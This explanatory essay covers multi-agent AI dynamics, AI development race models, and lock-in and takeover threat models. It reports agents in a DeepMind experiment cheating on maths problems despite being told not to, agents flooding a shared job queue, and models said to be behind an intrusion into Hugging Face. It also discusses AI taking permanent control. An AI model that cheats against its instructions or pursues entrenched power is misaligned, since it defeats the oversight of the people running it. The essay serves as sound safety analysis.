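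Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started building a computer game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a test with a shared job queue, the agents sent so many requests to get their own work through that the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million in one run. Such similarity can end a stable state abruptly, as can happen among stag hunters who all hear the same rumour.

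Interaction can also improve results. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient but found mostly different flaws.

These experiments used artificial tasks and mostly identical agents, so they don't establish how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that a group's performance can't be inferred from a single agent's score. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that developers' published safety reports still contain very few tests of groups of agents.

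### When cheating and reporting both spread

In 2026, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems and told them to collaborate and not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 9 per cent dismissed the rule outright and 5 per cent cheated after first refusing to. Another 24 per cent objected to the cheating or reported it without being asked, and the remaining 62 per cent never noticed the cheating.

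Both cheating and warning could spread among the agents. Each successful cheat gave other agents an example to copy and more evidence that nobody was enforcing the rule. Agents who received a warning knew what to look for and could warn others in turn. The shares alone don't show how many objectors learned of the cheating from a warning and how many discovered it themselves.

The agents reported cheating through a channel that they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it during the run. No one penalised the cheats or withdrew their credit, so more reports did not make cheating less rewarding, and the cheats' success continued to attract others to it.

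The group seems to have had enough observers for enforcement to work. If each of 24 reporters had a 10 per cent chance of noticing an act of cheating, at least one would notice it 92 per cent of the time. A penalty only 9 per cent larger than the gain from cheating would then have been enough to deter it. Farmers on the irrigation canals that Ostrom studied also watched their neighbours, but there someone had the authority to impose a fine.

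Someone would still have to check the reports before acting on them. If each of the 24 wrongly accused a given honest agent 1 per cent of the time, that agent would face at least one false accusation 21 per cent of the time. Punishing every accused agent would also make honesty less rewarding.

### A low threshold works both ways

In the naming game with two equally good names, when agents remember five partners, 17 per cent of the population can bring in the new name, and the same share can later bring back the old one. When agents remember only three partners, 11 per cent is enough for either change. A designer who makes it easier for good conventions to spread may therefore also make them easier to displace.

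To protect a good convention, the designer has to make the two thresholds different. Suppose a match on the new name earns 2 and a match on the old name still earns 1. Players then choose the new name if at least two of their last five partners used it. The critical mass needed to introduce the new name falls from 17 to 3 per cent, and the critical mass needed to restore the old one rises to 40 per cent.

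The same payoffs would make a bad convention just as hard to remove. If the new behaviour is a form of cheating that earns agents twice as much, a committed 3 per cent can establish it, and 40 per cent would have to refuse persistently to end it. A convention's resistance to change is therefore not evidence that it is good. Before making a convention easier to adopt, a designer should check which other behaviours the same change would reward.

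The designer can also change the thresholds over time, for example by giving agents short memories while a good convention spreads and longer ones afterwards. Increasing the number of partners each agent remembers from three to 11 raises the critical mass from 11 to 24 per cent. But if the convention turns out to be harmful, the longer memory will also make it harder to replace.

A formal procedure for changing the rules can help with this problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits for every member. If agents had to follow a convention until a similar vote changed it, a committed minority of 3 per cent would have only 3 per cent of the votes. A large majority could also replace a harmful convention without waiting for it to collapse. The vote would need a reliable list of eligible voters, because otherwise an operator could win it by making enough copies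 of an agent.

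## The race between AI developers and the prospect of lasting lock-in

The companies that build AI agents also respond to one another. If safety work takes time, a careful developer may lose the race to a careless one, so every developer has a reason to do less of it. Several researchers have modelled this race to find out when careful development is stable. Others have asked what happens after the race, since the winner might be able to make its advantage permanent.

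### How much safety survives a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

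A team earns 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team earns 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains dse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

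s = µ/(en)

The n teams choose full safety if µ is at least en, where e is the enmity between them. Otherwise, each team gains by cutting its precautions when everyone is above a safety level of µ/(en) and by adding to them when everyone is below it. This negative feedback makes the race settle at that level, which may be very low. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, while five choose one fifth and face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as halving the number of teams.

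Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about skill. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% chance of disaster | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

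Knowing the teams' skills adds danger because a team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to win. When all the skills are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team allows a safety level of 0.3. If the leader were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it.

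This result concerns information about skill. Information about precautions could have the opposite effect, because it would let teams agree to be careful and check that the others were keeping the agreement.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reduced the decision to two options, careful or careless. Careless teams work v times as fast, but with probability r they suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. In a short race, the final prize outweighs anything a team earns along the way. If two careful teams earn 1 each, the payoffs are then roughly:

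| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team earns | 1 | 0 |
| Careless team earns | 2v(1 − r) | v(1 − r) |

Suppose careless teams are v = 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two teams do better if both are careful than if both are careless when r is above 1 − 1/v, or 33 per cent. But neither has a reason to stay careful until r exceeds 1 − 1/(2v), or 67 per cent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma between these values and a stag hunt above them. With r at 75 per cent, carefulness spreads only if more than 60 per cent of teams are already careful. Being careful becomes risk dominant once r exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent.

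Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone, because teams would all prefer to be careful but tend to end up careless. The zone grows with more teams, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless and wins.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. In one example, the risk of a setback is 60 per cent and others have a 10 per cent chance of detecting careless work in each round. A careful team earns 1 against a careful rival and 0.84 against a careless one, while a careless team earns 0.86 and 0.79 respectively, so being careful is better whatever the rival does. In a short race with the same risk, being careless is better whatever the rival does. The belief that powerful AI is close can therefore be enough to make careful development unstable.

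Han and colleagues also conclude that when r is below 33 per cent, regulators should leave careless teams alone in a short race. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* similarly warns that penalising every careless team can reduce welfare. But Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. With r at 30 per cent, careless teams earn 1.05 each, instead of the 1 they would earn by being careful. If the setback could kill people outside the race, few of those people would accept a 30 per cent risk so that developers could earn 5 per cent more.

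### When two countries race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, representing the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

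Suppose A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. Accelerating to catch up with a rival raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent, which is also worth 18. In general, the gain in either case is (½ − x)(A − B). The first country to accelerate also causes the loss c, but the second adds nothing to it.

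If c is less than 18, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If c is greater than 18, the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. A country then prefers to hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 18/c. This threshold is 60 per cent when c = 30 and 18 per cent when c = 100. An agreement to hold back that would be stable once in place can therefore fail to start if the countries don't trust each other enough.

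Small changes in the assumed payoffs produce different games:

| Change to the example with c = 10 | Gain from accelerating | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The country that comes second gets 70 instead of 40 | 9 | Two equilibria, as in a stag hunt |
| Accelerating alone wins 65 per cent of the time instead of 80 | 9 | Two equilibria, as in a stag hunt |
| c is 30 instead of 10 | 18 | Two equilibria, as in a stag hunt |
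| A second accelerating country adds another 30 to the loss | 18 | One country accelerates and the other holds back |

Nobody knows the real values, and governments may disagree about them. If one country believes c is 10 while its rival believes it is 30, the first accelerates and the second follows. The model is more useful for finding ways to change the race than for predicting it. Judging by the second row, for example, a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could make restraint possible even if the danger stays the same.

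*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a model in which the United States and China each make a single decision. Cooperation would bring both the most growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated decisions and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Adding these dangers would correspond to raising c in the earlier model.

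The two RAND papers differ on whether repetition helps sustain restraint. In a version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives, and if one accelerates, both do so from then on. Suppose the original numbers apply, with c = 10, and pace does not affect income before AGI. A country that breaks the agreement loses 10 in any case, but gains 18 if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Restraint is then stable if the chance of this happening is below 10/18, or 56 per cent.

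If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the rival has seven rounds to detect the violation and respond, but only two if the chance is 30 per cent. Inspections that are fast enough while AGI is far off may therefore become too slow as it gets closer.

### What a call to slow down can change

A total of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone.

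Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies welcomed the idea. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were behind the intrusion into Hugging Face.

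A letter can change what developers expect of each other, though it doesn't change what they gain by racing or help them check what rivals are doing. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In the example with c = 30, raising each side's confidence in the other from 50 to 70 per cent could be enough, but with c = 10, no amount of confidence would help.

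Another signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, described a situation closer to the second case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes him as writing that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if this is bad for humanity. If he is right, developers' payoffs need to change as well as their expectations. The letter might still help indirectly by convincing other developers or governments that the shared danger is larger than they thought.

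The same test applies to other ways of slowing the race:

| Measure | Does it change payoffs? | Does it help with verification? | Does it change expectations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter or essay | No | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluators who work inside each company | Only if someone acts on their findings | Yes | Yes, if rivals accept them too |
| Voluntary accord without penalties | Only through reputation | Only if it includes inspections | Yes |
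| Agreement with inspections and penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only one company lets evaluators in, its rivals learn how careful it is, but it learns nothing about them. Evaluators should also be careful about what they publish, because according to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, revealing exactly which company is ahead, and by how much, could make the race more dangerous. Evaluators could instead report whether each company is keeping to agreed precautions.

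A voluntary accord could be enough if each developer already prefers to hold back when the others do. Otherwise the accord needs a penalty for accelerating, much as the Montreal Protocol needed trade restrictions. In the example with c = 10, a penalty above 8 removes the incentive to be the first to break the agreement, and a penalty above 18 makes holding back better even if the rival accelerates.

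Even some supporters doubt the idea will work. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the letter but thinks deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The Decoder reports that he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

### Why an AI-run institution might last

The prize in these models has so far been a single payoff, but some researchers think it might include the power to decide how the world works for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. An institution would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.7 in a million to have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

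Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AI systems could keep an exact record of what its founders wanted. Error correction would protect the record from damage, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. If the AI systems changed as they learned, they could restart a copy of an original system and ask it to judge a new situation.

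The institution could also put important decisions to a vote among several AI systems. If each of five systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of drifting from the original values, a majority drifts only about once in 100,000 cases. But copies of one system may share a flaw and drift together, so the systems would need different backgrounds.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Their argument assumes that people learn how to give AI systems lasting goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They think that if people don't learn this but keep building more capable systems, AI might take control permanently, which would be another kind of lock-in.

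William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds other reasons why an early advantage might last. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. Rivals might also disappear or lose the ability to conquer each other.

MacAskill suggests that a group could start with much less than permanent control. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for 20 more, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the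 chance starts at 10 per cent but halves with each stage, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

### How people could lose influence without a winner

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people might lose control gradually, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They called this gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and governments have mostly served people, in part because they depended on them to work, buy, vote and fight. This dependence creates negative feedback that corrects institutions when they neglect people. For example, workers can strike, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive.

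If AI does more of the work, this feedback weakens. A strike that would stop most of a company's production today might hardly affect a company run by AI. Businesses that replaced people would also gain money and influence, which they could use to secure laws that favoured further replacement. Each company or government might gain by replacing more people with AI, as developers do by accelerating, even if most people ended up worse off.

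Gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, because people might keep their votes and property even if nobody needed their labour. But those rights protect people only if courts and governments keep enforcing them. Kulveit and colleagues described plausible feedback loops but didn't measure their strength, so their argument doesn't show how quickly people would lose influence or when they could no longer recover it.

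Beliefs could become locked in through a similar loop. Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and what people then write helps train later models. In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed the lock-in hypothesis, which is that this loop could reduce the diversity of beliefs and entrench false ones.

Suppose that in each round a group learns one new fact and consults a model trained on the group's earlier beliefs. The group mistakes the model's answer for new evidence and gives it a tenth as much weight as everything it already knew. The first ten facts then keep 61 per cent of the influence on the group's beliefs, however many more it learns. Without the model, the first ten of 1,000 facts would have 1 per cent. If the first few facts were misleading, the group would stay wrong and become increasingly confident.

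Qiu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with simulations and with records of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after some new versions appeared, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but each new version may have attracted different users or changed how people used it. Conversations with a chatbot also reveal only part of what people believe, so the data don't establish that anyone's beliefs have become permanently fixed.

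### Why earlier orders did not last

People have often believed that their political order was permanent. China's first emperor expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it fell about 15 years after he unified the country. Few observers in 1980 expected the Soviet Union to disappear within 12 years. If predictions of permanence have failed this often, a new one needs strong evidence.

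MacAskill replies that past change doesn't prove that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while, then settles in one slot. He argues that death, new technology and foreign rivals caused much of the change in history, and that advanced AI could remove all three.

MacAskill's reply weakens the historical argument, but it doesn't show that lock-in is near. It depends on several technologies that don't yet exist, and on one group using them before others can stop it. The technologies could also create new kinds of disruption. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter, and he expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be.

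Lock-in can be very harmful even if it does not last forever. A regime that used AI to stay in power for 200 years would last far less than the millions of years Finnveden discusses, but several generations would have to live under it.

### Would several powerful systems balance each other?

One way to avoid a permanent winner is to have many powerful AI systems that limit one another. No single failure would then affect everything, and no owner would have all the power. Supporters can point to ecosystems and markets, where many competitors have coexisted for a long time.

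Today's ecosystems and markets are weak evidence that AI systems will reach a stable balance, because we mostly see the ones that survived. If 1,000 systems start and only 20 become stable, a later observer finds those 20 and few traces of the rest. Most new companies fail, and an introduced snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds. These failures don't show that a balance between AI systems is unlikely. But even a stable balance might leave no place for people, just as Guam's forests still exist without most of their birds.

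Human societies may also be a poor guide because nobody can run a country or an army alone. An AI system that could copy itself might not need partners, so it would have less to lose from a conflict. If attacking is also easier than defending, whoever strikes first has an advantage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a balance based on threats. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country wouldn't try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. In the example with c = 10, a country that accelerates first gains 8 overall. If sabotage would reduce its payoff by 40, a 20 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to remove that gain.

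But a country that carried out the threat might start a war, so its rival may not believe the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that it isn't credible. If he is right, the result may be closer to Root's equilibrium, in which countries sabotage each other and still race.

A stable balance could also come from strong defences. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a way past them, but very advanced technology might make the advantage permanent. Whoever held resources when that happened could keep them indefinitely, so a lasting balance could be another form of lock-in.

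### Developers who choose different equilibria

Even developers who want their agents to cooperate may fail to make them compatible. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the design of an agent as a move in a game between developers. The game has many equilibria, some of which correspond to different ideas of fairness.

Suppose two agents can divide the benefits of a project so that each gets 3, or so that one gets 5 and the other gets 2. If they can't agree, both get nothing. One developer trains its agents to insist on equal shares, while the other trains its agents to insist on the largest total. Each design works perfectly with copies of itself, and neither developer would gain by changing its design if its agents met only copies of themselves. But an agent of one design never reaches agreement with an agent of the other, so both get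 nothing.

Developers who choose independently are likely to choose different ideas of fairness. If each chooses at random among four reasonable ideas, two developers will make the same choice 25 per cent of the time, but five will all make the same choice only 0.4 per cent of the time.

Clifton's second problem concerns what agents believe about each other before they have much evidence. Suppose an agent threatens to cause damage worth 50 unless another agent pays it 10. The target should pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. If the first agent estimates that the target puts this chance at 30 per cent, it expects payment and commits to the threat. If the target actually puts the chance at 10 per cent, it refuses, and the first agent causes the damage. With a shared estimate, the first agent would have known that the threat would fail.

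Developers could avoid both problems by building a single agent together. They could also agree on a set of compatible agents, or at least on procedures for the most dangerous disputes, such as how to judge whether an offer is fair or a threat is real. A commenter on Clifton's post objected that developers who can agree on all this could deploy one agent instead. Clifton replied that they might agree on a fair compromise and still have different goals, in which case each would need a way to punish the others for breaking the agreement. Agreeing on a few procedures also requires much less trust than building an agent together.

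### Fixing a good state or keeping the ability to change it

If AI makes very durable institutions possible, people who live under a good system may want to make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that some kinds of stability may be crucial for values such as liberal democracy to survive. If nothing is locked in, a dictator could still take power and make their own rule permanent. Very durable institutions could also enforce a lasting ban on weapons of mass destruction.

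Lock-in is dangerous because the founders may be wrong. Most past societies would have locked in some rules that people now find appalling. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their elders' views. To prevent any change in its values, an institution might even have to stop people and AI systems from thinking about certain questions.

As a rough illustration, suppose the founders have an 80 per cent chance of choosing good rules now, which would rise to 95 per cent if they spent a generation learning more. In the meantime, someone might seize power and impose bad rules. Waiting is better than locking in the rules now only if the chance of this is below about 16 per cent. The trade-off is the same as with competing technologies, but here a mistake could last much longer.

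Designers could instead fix only a procedure for making decisions. One of Finnveden's examples is a rule that future decisions about civilisation must be democratic. Under this rule, later generations could change almost everything except their ability to make changes. But someone still has to decide who can vote, including whether AI systems can, and a majority could use a fair vote to entrench a bad policy.

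Agreements could also expire unless people renew them. MacAskill thinks that countries might want AI-enforced treaties to avoid the harm of war, and that these need not last indefinitely. Suppose such a treaty limited AI development for 20 years. If the group that enforced the treaty could also extend it, it could use each period to secure the next. MacAskill calls this process escape velocity. A safer treaty would let people who don't control its enforcement decide whether to renew it, and would require the enforcing systems to shut down unless those people renewed it.
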